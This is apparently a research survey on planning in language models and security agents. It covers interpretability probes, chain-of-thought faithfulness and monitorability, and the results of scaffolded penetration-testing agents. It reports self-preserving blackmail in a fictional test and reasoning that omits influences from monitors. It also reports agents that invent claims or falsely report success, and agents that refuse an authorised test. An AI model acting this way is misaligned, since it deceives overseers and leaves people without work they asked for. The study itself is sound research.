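In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planned words were represented at the line break. Ma and Rui looked for similar representations in 14 open models from three families. Probes at the line break worked better in larger models. In the Gemma-3 family, probe accuracy at the line break exceeded accuracy at the next position by 0.11 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest.

Patching gave different results. The table shows how often the second line used the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui patched all layers at one position.

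| Model | Last word of the first line patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. A probe could read the rhyme there in Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but only Gemma-3-27B used it. Changing the activation in the other two made almost no difference. Probes alone would therefore have led researchers to conclude that all three models had a plan at the line break.

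In Gemma-3-27B, influence over the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break partway through the model's 62 layers. In the early layers, patching the last word changes the rhyme. Around layer 30, this effect drops sharply and the effect of patching the line break rises, reaching 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads, which copy information from the last word to the line break. Patching only that route changed the rhyme in 57% of cases.

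Size alone can't explain which models do this, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and doesn't. A model doesn't need 27 billion parameters to do it either. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break also works in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. The patching results rest on only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, and the plausible range for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that a patched activation might influence the output in a way that the model's own activation at that position normally does not.

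A model that does not use the line break may still plan at another point. It can keep referring back to the rhyme word while it writes and prepare the ending a few words ahead.

### How far ahead, and whether alternatives survive

Researchers looked for internal look-ahead in game-playing networks before they found it in language models. Ma and Rui cite a 2024 study in which Jenner and colleagues reported evidence of it in a chess-playing network. Games have clear future states and several possible continuations, so it is easier to investigate how far ahead a network plans and whether it represents more than one option.

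Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, created similar conditions for language models by training small ones on artificial tasks. They compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and measured how much the codes for the prompt revealed about the codes for later output. Their measure was mutual information:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

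Here $p(a,b)$ is how often code $a$ for the prompt occurs together with code $b$ for the later output, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are how often each occurs overall. The result is zero if the two are unrelated.

When the task was to continue sentences from an invented grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the other task, the prompt listed the links between numbered points in random order, and the model had to write a path from the start to the goal. On short routes, with two points in between, the activations held more information about the second point than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. On routes with four points in between, information about the later points also stayed comparatively high. The models thus computed further ahead when the task required it.

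Each route-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no points with them. When a model trained in the usual way solved a short problem, its activations before it answered held 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it did not take as about the decoy. On the longer problems, where it was right only 60% of the time, the ratio fell to 1.45.

These results only meet the weaker standard of evidence, because the researchers altered nothing. The prompt contains every link, so activations that merely summarised it could also reveal something about later steps. Any computation that works out which points connect the start to the goal would represent both correct routes, so finding both doesn't show that the model compared them or could switch routes if one became blocked.

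With ordinary prose, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, asked how much of the next paragraph is present at the break before it. They took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at that point and transferred them to a copy of the model that had seen no other text, which then continued writing. They also trained a simple map from the activations to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, from which another program reconstructed a text. They scored the results by similarity to the original paragraph:

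| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Copy with no information | 0.20 |
| Copy with the transferred activations | 0.43 |
| Copy with the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction from the map | 0.55 |
| Model with the full preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations contained about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens, which is often enough to give the topic but few details. Pochinkov and colleagues had less success recovering an outline of the whole answer from the activations just after the prompt. They got the subject at least moderately right in 54% of cases, and even minimal details in only 24%. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the next paragraph's topic was almost absent just before the break and appeared at the break. They call the model "relatively myopic". Transferring activations to a copy of the model shows that the copy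 can use the information in them, which a probe does not show, but the original model may not have used it in the same way.

### The gap between couplets and agents

None of these studies involves an agent, a tool or a security task. The longest plan for which they give causal evidence covers one line of verse, and the largest open model they tested has 70 billion parameters. The rhyme experiments don't show whether an intention, such as using a saved login on a later machine, can persist in a model's activations across many turns of tool output and influence which tool the model calls.

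The methods are also difficult to apply to agents. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it took a few hours of human work to understand what its tools revealed about a prompt of tens of words, and an agent's context can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Patching takes less work, but it requires pairs of prompts that differ in one known way and an outcome that is easy to check, such as a rhyme. Two attempts at the same network attack soon differ in many ways. An agent also has less need to keep a long plan in its activations, because it can write the plan down and read it again at the next turn.

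## Whether the written reasoning guides what the agent does

An agent's chain of thought often reads like planning. It may name a target, compare two routes and give a reason for taking one. This text is evidence of planning only if changing it would have changed what the agent did. Researchers can test this by editing the text, which is much easier than editing activations.

### Four behaviours and what they are worth

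Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, identified four behaviours that make a chain of thought resemble a search more than a straight calculation. In subgoal setting, the model proposes an intermediate target before working on it. In verification, it checks a result against the conditions of the problem. In backtracking, it abandons a failed approach for another, and in backward chaining, it reasons from the goal to what the goal requires. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses the same four behaviours to classify reasoning steps, and counts a step as backtracking only if it reverses course.

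Gandhi and colleagues studied why the same reinforcement learning improves some models far more than others. They used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small open models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, were about equally bad at it at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown all four behaviours more often from the start, and its improvement coincided with a rise in checking and backtracking.

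To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, the researchers briefly trained Llama on worked examples that displayed them, then gave it the same reinforcement learning. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples filled with meaningless placeholder text of the same length left it at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement. Examples that showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

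This is good evidence that such habits help a model learn, at least for small models playing a game that consists largely of trying combinations. It is weaker evidence about planning, because when the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining, which are closer to planning. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviours to depend on the task. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and just tried one combination after another, so a count of checking phrases would have missed much of what it was doing.

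### Removing a step, or altering it

In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues measured how much a single sentence affects the final answer. They cut the chain of thought just before the sentence, had the model continue 100 times, and used the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They then compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence:

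$$\text{importance}=\sum_a p'(a)\,\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is how often the model gives answer $a$ with the sentence kept, and $p'(a)$ is how often it does so with the sentence replaced. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

Sentences that stated a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, had more effect than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. A calculation can be essential and still score low, because the model would have done it anyway once its plan required it. The main analysis covers only 20 chains of thought, from one 14-billion-parameter model working on ten maths problems.

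A model often restores a deleted idea a few sentences later, so *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole chain. It tested this on a fictional scenario where models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to whether it blackmailed anyone. Sentences that set out the plan were harder to remove and had more effect. The chains would therefore have misled a reader about the model's motive but told them something about its plan.

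In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that the small model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. When the error was a false statement in words, it reached the final answer in 6.5% of cases on school maths, 22% on general knowledge and 41% on harder reasoning tasks. When the error was an altered number, the rate ranged from 3.9% on school maths to 64.5% on difficult arithmetic. The model relied more on its written reasoning where it was less able to find the answer without it.

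A low figure doesn't by itself show that the model ignores the text, since a model that notices and corrects an error is also using the text. Jia and Mu had another model separate corrections from cases where Gemma silently ignored the error. The share it classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions, and the instructions that best matched human readers gave 89%. Inserted errors may also understate the influence of a model's own reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions had little effect, but sentences with the same meaning that the model itself might have written sometimes eliminated the behaviour.

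A chain of reasoning that determines the answer can still contain a lot of text that has no effect on it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that the answer often settles within a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the text by up to 55% and hardly affected the scores. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared the written reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, with their activations. On easy recall questions, a probe could read the final answer from the activations long before the text revealed it. This gap was smaller on hard science questions. Backtracking, such as writing "wait", seems to be more than a verbal habit, because it occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed a large change in the answer the model favoured.

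### An agent that had to keep track of locked files

Most of these experiments end in an answer rather than an action. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested small agents on a task where the right action depends on a changing situation. The agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive and leave locked files alone. It saw at the start which files were locked. Every second turn, a background program toggled the lock on one file and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The history always contained enough information to work this out.

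Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file. When the model reasoned before each action, the rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%, even if the scaffold deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

The experimenters then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a particular file was locked, and gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other history in the pair. With the reasoning it had written for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of them, almost as often as it moved the file when it was unlocked. The swapped reasoning had overridden the facts in the agent's context. When the lock had changed since the start, swapping the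 reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The agent apparently followed its conclusion about what to do, whether or not the stated facts supported it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes similar behavior in other agents, which carried out their stated decisions but failed to draw the correct conclusions from their own reasoning. An agent's stated decision may therefore be a good guide to its next action even when that decision doesn't follow from the reasoning before it.

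Old reasoning can also do harm. In 75 cases, the history contained a correct note that a file was unlocked, and the program then locked the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when its notes were in the context, and in only 10 when they were not. Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 only to 21. A plan written early in a long attack could go out of date in the same way, for example when someone changes a password. However, the experiment used a small task and two models from one developer, and in longer runs of 16 turns, keeping the full reasoning reduced errors from 4.6% to 1.7%.

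### Hints that the model does not mention

Another method is to ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the answer, the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. Researchers call a chain of thought "unfaithful" if it leaves out or misrepresents what led to the answer.

The results from 2025 were mixed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions with no planted hint. Some models justified answers that came from an unstated bias, and others took plainly illogical shortcuts. This was less common in reasoning models but did occur.

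Measured rates of faithfulness depend a good deal on the classifier. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier labelled 69.7% of the chains of thought faithful and another labelled 82.6% faithful. Results also depend on which text is examined. By a rough keyword count, acknowledgment of the hint appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought and in none of its final answers, so an agent's closing report may omit influences that appear in its reasoning.

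A model's written reasoning can help cause its answer even when it leaves out a hint that also influenced that answer. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint had swayed a model, and for each one a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint. They copied each chain, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted runs.

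This distinction helps with a dispute between two papers. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model, and estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using the technique do so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that the hint test treats omission as unfaithfulness, although no step-by-step account could include everything a network computes. Both points seem right, but for agents it is more useful to ask whether the text contains the steps that matter to the action.

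### When a task is too hard to do without writing

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, examined this question in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can use a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in the text. If a hint takes several steps to decipher, the model has to do some of that work in writing.

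METR gave models maths questions that those models had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser. The models' written reasoning did not reliably acknowledge the use of a clue, even a complex one. METR therefore also used a looser standard, which the reasoning met if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in deciphering it. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, only three plausibly failed this standard. A separate model, given the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

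These figures probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. The models often ignored the clues on their own, so METR prompted them to use the clues, which it acknowledges may have made them mention the clues more often. The prompt doesn't explain the whole result, because a model that has to write out its reasoning to decipher a clue will leave traces of it whether or not it was told to use the clue.

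It is unclear whether the result carries over to long security tasks. No model could work out a 30-step attack without writing anything, but each step may be easy. If one output contains a login and the next machine requires one, the model may connect them without any written reasoning. METR's argument applies better to a step that combines distant facts, such as a login from the first machine, a list of who may use the archive, and the time passwords change. The task with the locked files is a small version of this. Qwen3-8B's error rate there was about 10 to 16 times as high without reasoning, yet more than three quarters of its attempts still respected the locks. Written reasoning can be very useful to an agent without being necessary, and METR's guarantee is weaker in such cases.

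Newer models may also be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Reasoning that only resembles a search

A chain of thought full of alternatives and second thoughts may look like a careful search without being one. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call an exploration systematic if it makes only allowed moves, reaches a goal, and visits only states that help find a solution or rule something out. They tested reasoning models on eight computational tasks and found skipped branches, returns to the wrong earlier choice, and conclusions that didn't match the reasoning before them. In a puzzle about making 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, several times. Another alternated between the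 same two attempts about 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

They also give a simple model of why this may go unnoticed on short tasks. Suppose the problem is a tree with two branches at each choice, $d$ levels deep, with $m$ solutions at the bottom. If $q$ is the chance that the model doesn't overlook the branch it needs at a given choice, it finds at least one solution with probability

$$p=1-(1-q^{\,d-1})^m$$

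With $q=0.9$ and five solutions, this is 99.5% for a tree five levels deep, 52% for 20 levels and 8% for 40. The formula treats the solutions as independent, which they wouldn't be if they shared branches, and it omits any feedback that might send the model back to a missed branch. But it shows how a fault with little effect on a short exercise can ruin a long one.

Models can also give up on good ideas too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, found that two open reasoning models changed ideas about five times as often in wrong answers as in right ones, and used over three times as much text. Harder problems could explain both the switching and the errors, and *SmartSwitch* (2025) confirms that premature switching becomes more frequent as problems get harder. Wang and colleagues argue that the models did abandon good ideas, because over 70% of the wrong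 answers contained at least one idea that would have led to the right one. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because their automatic judge accepted about 18% of bad ideas. If its mistakes were independent, it would find a "correct" idea in 87% of answers made up of ten bad ones. Their intervention is better evidence, because one of the models became more accurate when they made words such as "alternatively" less likely.

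The choice of approach can be rather arbitrary. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that, in models trained on the output of larger ones, starting the reasoning with "Let" instead of "To" could greatly change its structure, length and accuracy on the same question. Many of the models in these studies are also small or date from early 2025, and the recent results on formal planning tasks show that newer models can keep track of far longer solutions.

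Security agents show related faults. *CTFExplorer* (2026) describes how dead ends produced many short-lived agents with fragmented reasoning. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes agents that committed to one path too early.

Agents also report work they didn't do. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on research agents, cites an audit that found 114 integrity failures, most of them claims of work that never took place or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, presented accurate tables from result files and three invented claims in the same tone. One of the invented claims was about what a particular program did. The model admitted the inventions after the user noticed inconsistencies in its account of the experimental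 design, challenged it and checked the source documents. A single session doesn't establish how common this is, but it shows that confident wording isn't evidence that a model has checked its claims.

### What a transcript can establish

A full transcript of an agent's run contains the model's words, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The scaffold or the test network can record the calls and outputs independently of what the model writes about them. Those records alone are enough to support many claims about a run.

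| Claim about a run | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent tested a login before reporting that it worked | The tool call and its output |
| It used a login from the first machine on the sixth | The tool calls and outputs |
| It returned to a path that had already failed | The tool calls and outputs |
| It considered another route and rejected it | The chain of thought, taken on trust |
| It expected to need the login later | Words written before the later machine came into view |
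| It saved the login because of that expectation | Reruns with the reasoning or the situation changed |

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) shows how much an investigator can learn from an agent's actions. Its software reconstructs each run of a capture-the-flag task, locates where the agent exploited a weakness and where the flag first appeared, and checks whether the agent's behaviour supports the result. This distinguishes flags obtained through a real break-in from those the agent guessed, looked up or remembered from a published solution. The method can rule out some forms of recall, but it can't rule out that the agent broke in by replaying a familiar routine.

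Tool outputs can mislead too. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a search tool returned 20 documents without disclosing the limits of its search, and an agent claimed that no others existed. A second model, asked to verify the claim against the same output, accepted it. Agents made far fewer such claims when the tools disclosed their limits. A record of a check therefore proves that the agent ran it, but not that the check was adequate.

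Reasoning written before an event is more useful than an explanation given afterwards. If an agent writes on the first machine that a login will probably open the archive, and many turns later it does, the agent had a relevant prediction, but it might have tried the login everywhere without it. Testers could check by restoring the run to the moment before the choice, replacing the prediction with one that points elsewhere, and seeing whether the next action changes. Even a plan that passes this test may explain only part of the outcome. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), which analyses attacks on two simulated company networks, notes that the quality of a plan for one task need not match the main explanation for the whole run.

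## What the scaffold adds: tools, memory and division of labour

The same language model can succeed with one scaffold and fail with another. Some scaffolds store notes, divide the work among several copies of a model, or restart the model when it stops. An observer may credit the model with foresight or persistence that came partly from the scaffold.

### The weakness behind each part

Without tools, a model would have to guess what a program would print. According to Nie and colleagues, an agent's range of tools largely determines which security tasks it can attempt. But more tools are not always better. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which agents did better with a few clearly defined tools.

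An ordinary tool call returns its output only when the program ends, and some programs don't end by themselves. A debugger, for example, halts another program partway and waits for instructions. An interactive session keeps the debugger open between turns, so the agent can respond to the program's output. Udeshi and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model working without such a session, opened an interactive analysis program and then tried to run that program's internal commands, apparently as if they were ordinary ones.

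Notes and summaries both make up for the limited context window. Notes stored outside the window preserve exact details, such as a login, but the agent has to realise there is something to look up. A summary of old context stays in front of the model but leaves details out, and whoever writes it must guess which ones will matter. This is hard on networks, where a login may become useful only several machines later. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) shows how fast the window fills. One test agent ran 108 commands and ended with a context of 54,000 tokens, and a single output contained over 30,000 characters of file paths.

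In a long run, the model may also lose track of the goal among all this output. Some scaffolds therefore use one copy of the model as a planner, which is given the goal and short reports, and other copies as executors, which are each given one task.

A checker guards against false reports of success by trying to reproduce what the agent reports, such as a flaw.

Several agents in parallel can follow up leads that a single agent would postpone and perhaps forget. They also make more attempts, so if one agent out of eight finds a way in, that is weaker evidence of good judgement than if it had been the only agent running.

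### Interactive tools and a separate planner

Abramovich and colleagues built EnIGMA, a security agent, around interactive tools. A single agent does the work, and a second language model summarises long outputs for it.

D-CIPHER, a system by Udeshi and colleagues, divides the work among three kinds of agent. A prompt writer explores the task and writes the starting instructions. The planner reads these, explores briefly, makes a plan and delegates one task. An executor with an empty history carries out that task and returns a summary, which the planner uses to revise the plan before delegating again. One capture-the-flag task supplied a file of numbers that supposedly encoded a QR code. The planner had an executor describe the file before deciding to convert it into an image and read the flag from it. The planner can run commands, but it lacks the tools for writing files and analysing programs,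 so it cannot easily do the whole job itself.

The table gives the share of capture-the-flag tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, solved with each scaffold. The plain agent runs a single loop.

| Scaffold | NYU CTF Bench (200 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) | HackTheBox (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 13.0% | 15.0% | 38.0% |
| EnIGMA | 13.5% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 22.5% | 44.0% |
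| D-CIPHER without the prompt writer | 22.0% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| D-CIPHER without the planner | 14.0% | not tested | not tested |

EnIGMA barely beat the plain agent on the largest collection and did worse on HackTheBox. This comparison may be unfair to EnIGMA, because Udeshi and colleagues took its results from the original paper but reran the plain agent with recently updated models. The interactive tools may still have helped with breaking into compiled programs, as one would expect. EnIGMA solved 18% of those tasks and the plain agent 7.7%, although that is only about seven tasks against three.

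D-CIPHER solved 38 tasks on NYU CTF Bench with its planner and 28 without it, when one executor had to do everything. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, removing the planner lowered the score only from 10.5% to 9%. That smaller drop could easily be chance, because the score fell by exactly as much when Udeshi and colleagues kept the planner and made GPT-4o's choice of tokens slightly less random. The larger drop doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the planner also brought extra turns and a better memory. A lone executor could take at most 100 turns and had access to only its last five actions and their results, whereas the full system could start one executor after another.

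Dividing the work gave no benefit when Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned and the smaller, weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku carried out the tasks. That system solved 13%, the same as the plain agent. Removing the prompt writer raised the score on NYU CTF Bench but lowered the Cybench score by one task.

### When software carries out the plan

Incalmo takes the separation further. The model chooses among five kinds of task instead of issuing commands: scan a network, move to another machine, gain more rights on a machine, look for information, and take data out. Software without a language model turns each choice into actions. Another program keeps a database of everything the attack has discovered. A third, which the model can consult, works out possible routes to a target by trying all combinations.

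Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo on a simulated network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Claude Sonnet 4 scanned the network from outside and took over a web server, which did not get it any further. It then took over another web server, used Incalmo to search it for information, and obtained logins for the databases. When the model requested the data, Incalmo found a path out of the network by itself.

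They then ran five attempts on each of 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo obtained at least one target in 37 networks. The best rival system, in which the same model wrote its own commands, did so in three. Incalmo obtained every target in only nine networks. In some of the others, it missed targets because the model stopped after the first.

On ten of the networks, Singer and colleagues removed parts of the system:

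| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The model chooses among 19 smaller actions instead of the five tasks | No success in any network, with any of ten models |
| The model cannot consult the database or the route finder | Success in one to five fewer networks, depending on the model |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 carries out all five tasks instead of the software | No success in the three networks tested |

With the full system, all ten models, including small ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, succeeded in six to nine of the ten networks. So even a weak model could choose well enough among five broad tasks, and the software supplied the technique and sometimes the route. The score of 37 out of 40 is therefore weak evidence that the model can plan an attack. The team that wrote the software also designed the networks, all the weaknesses were of known kinds, and nobody was defending the networks.

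The three failures are more informative about planning. Those networks required one scan from outside and another from inside, and the models didn't seem to account for the possibility that scanning from a different place could give a different result. Under the classical definition, they failed to predict how an action's effect depends on the current state.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

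In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents, with permission, on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The Stanford-led team paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws and asked them to work for at least ten hours. It also ran several existing agents and its own scaffold, ARTEMIS.

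In ARTEMIS, a supervising model receives a long to-do list, keeps notes and sends out sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor can assign a sub-agent to it at once. An average of 2.8 sub-agents worked at the same time, with a maximum of eight. A checker rejects findings that are irrelevant, outside the permitted scope or already reported, then tries to reproduce the rest. When the supervisor signals that it has finished, the scaffold summarises the work, clears the context and starts a new session. Lin and colleagues ran two versions for 16 hours and counted only the first ten hours. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other switched among five supervising models from three companies and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

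The total score was

$$S=\sum_i (T_i+W_i)$$

where $W_i$ runs from 1 for a finding of merely informational value to 8 for a critical one, and $T_i$ is its technical complexity. If $D_i$ is the difficulty of detecting the flaw and $E_i$ the difficulty of exploiting it, then $T_i=D_i+E_i$ for a participant who exploited it and $T_i=D_i-0.2E_i$ for one who only confirmed that it was there.

| Place | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
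|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent is a single-loop agent for security tests. Three other scaffolds found nothing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and MAPTA, a security system, refused the task, although ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models without a refusal. Incalmo had helped small models get through simulated networks, but on this real network it stalled while still exploring, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure.

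The mixed version's high rank doesn't depend much on the formula, since it also came second on severity alone and third by number of valid findings. But Lin and colleagues ran each version once and warn that the sample is too small for statistical tests. According to an appendix, they designed a second version of ARTEMIS after analysing how one of the top professionals had worked on this network. If the ranked runs used that version, the scaffold's design drew on a competitor's work.

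The professionals submitted 71 findings, and all but two were valid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22 between them, and seven of those were invalid or duplicates, despite the checker. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in when it hadn't. The server had returned a success code for sending the agent back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen the login page immediately.

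The lack of a graphical interface also hurt ARTEMIS on a Windows machine that eight of the ten professionals found a way to control through a web page. ARTEMIS reported minor faults on the same machine and moved on. But the lack helped on an old server whose page modern browsers would not load. The professionals gave up on it, while ARTEMIS got in using text commands.

Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, so they conclude that it struggled to recognise the flaws rather than to exploit them. It found three with the strongest hints, but only one when told just which machine to examine. A scaffold without such hints can give a model more time to search, but no information about which flaws to search for.

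The abstract compares $18 an hour for an agent with $60 for a professional. The $18 is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither version's cost includes the wages of the researcher who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them.

Working time may explain a large part of the gap between scaffolds. Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept restarting. Restarting Codex repeatedly for ten hours, with a summary of its earlier work each time, would show how much of ARTEMIS's lead came from its sub-agents and checker and how much from working longer.

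### Why a plain agent can be enough

On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 with GPT-5 and CyAgent scored 19.4 with the same model. This advantage disappeared on Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks, where ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, again with GPT-5. The Cybench difference is about one task, and Lin and colleagues attribute it to chance.

Changing the model mattered far more on these short tasks. CyAgent's score on Cybench ranged from 22.5% with OpenAI's o3-mini to 55% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When Udeshi and colleagues reran their plain agent with updated models, it came close to EnIGMA without any new parts. The paper on PentestGPT v2, an agent for penetration tests, also found that different designs converge as models improve.

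This is what we would expect if the parts of a scaffold compensate for particular weaknesses. A capture-the-flag task gives the agent few leads to remember, and checking the flag reveals false reports, so a notebook, a supervisor and a checker add little. The finding that simple agents are as good as elaborate ones therefore applies to short tasks. It may become true of longer ones as models get better at managing their own context, but the university test is evidence that it was not true in 2025.

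### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The clearest case outside security is ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring rules at the test's launch in March 2026. For each level, the score is

$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

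where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. Later levels count for more.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000.

The difference between the scaffolds was in memory. The Standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep during a game, so Astra had to decide what it would need later. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

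The 37-point gap could arise even if Astra completed every game on the Standard scaffold. Because the formula squares the ratio, an agent that completed every level with 26% more actions than the human reference would score about 63%. Some of the lost points may therefore be due to repeated exploration.

It is less clear which kind of memory mattered most. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there should be little reasoning to preserve, so access to the earlier conversation, in full or condensed, may explain much of the score. On 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

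OpenAI had argued for these features in July, with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old context. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI titled its own account *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two may use different baselines. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark are not.

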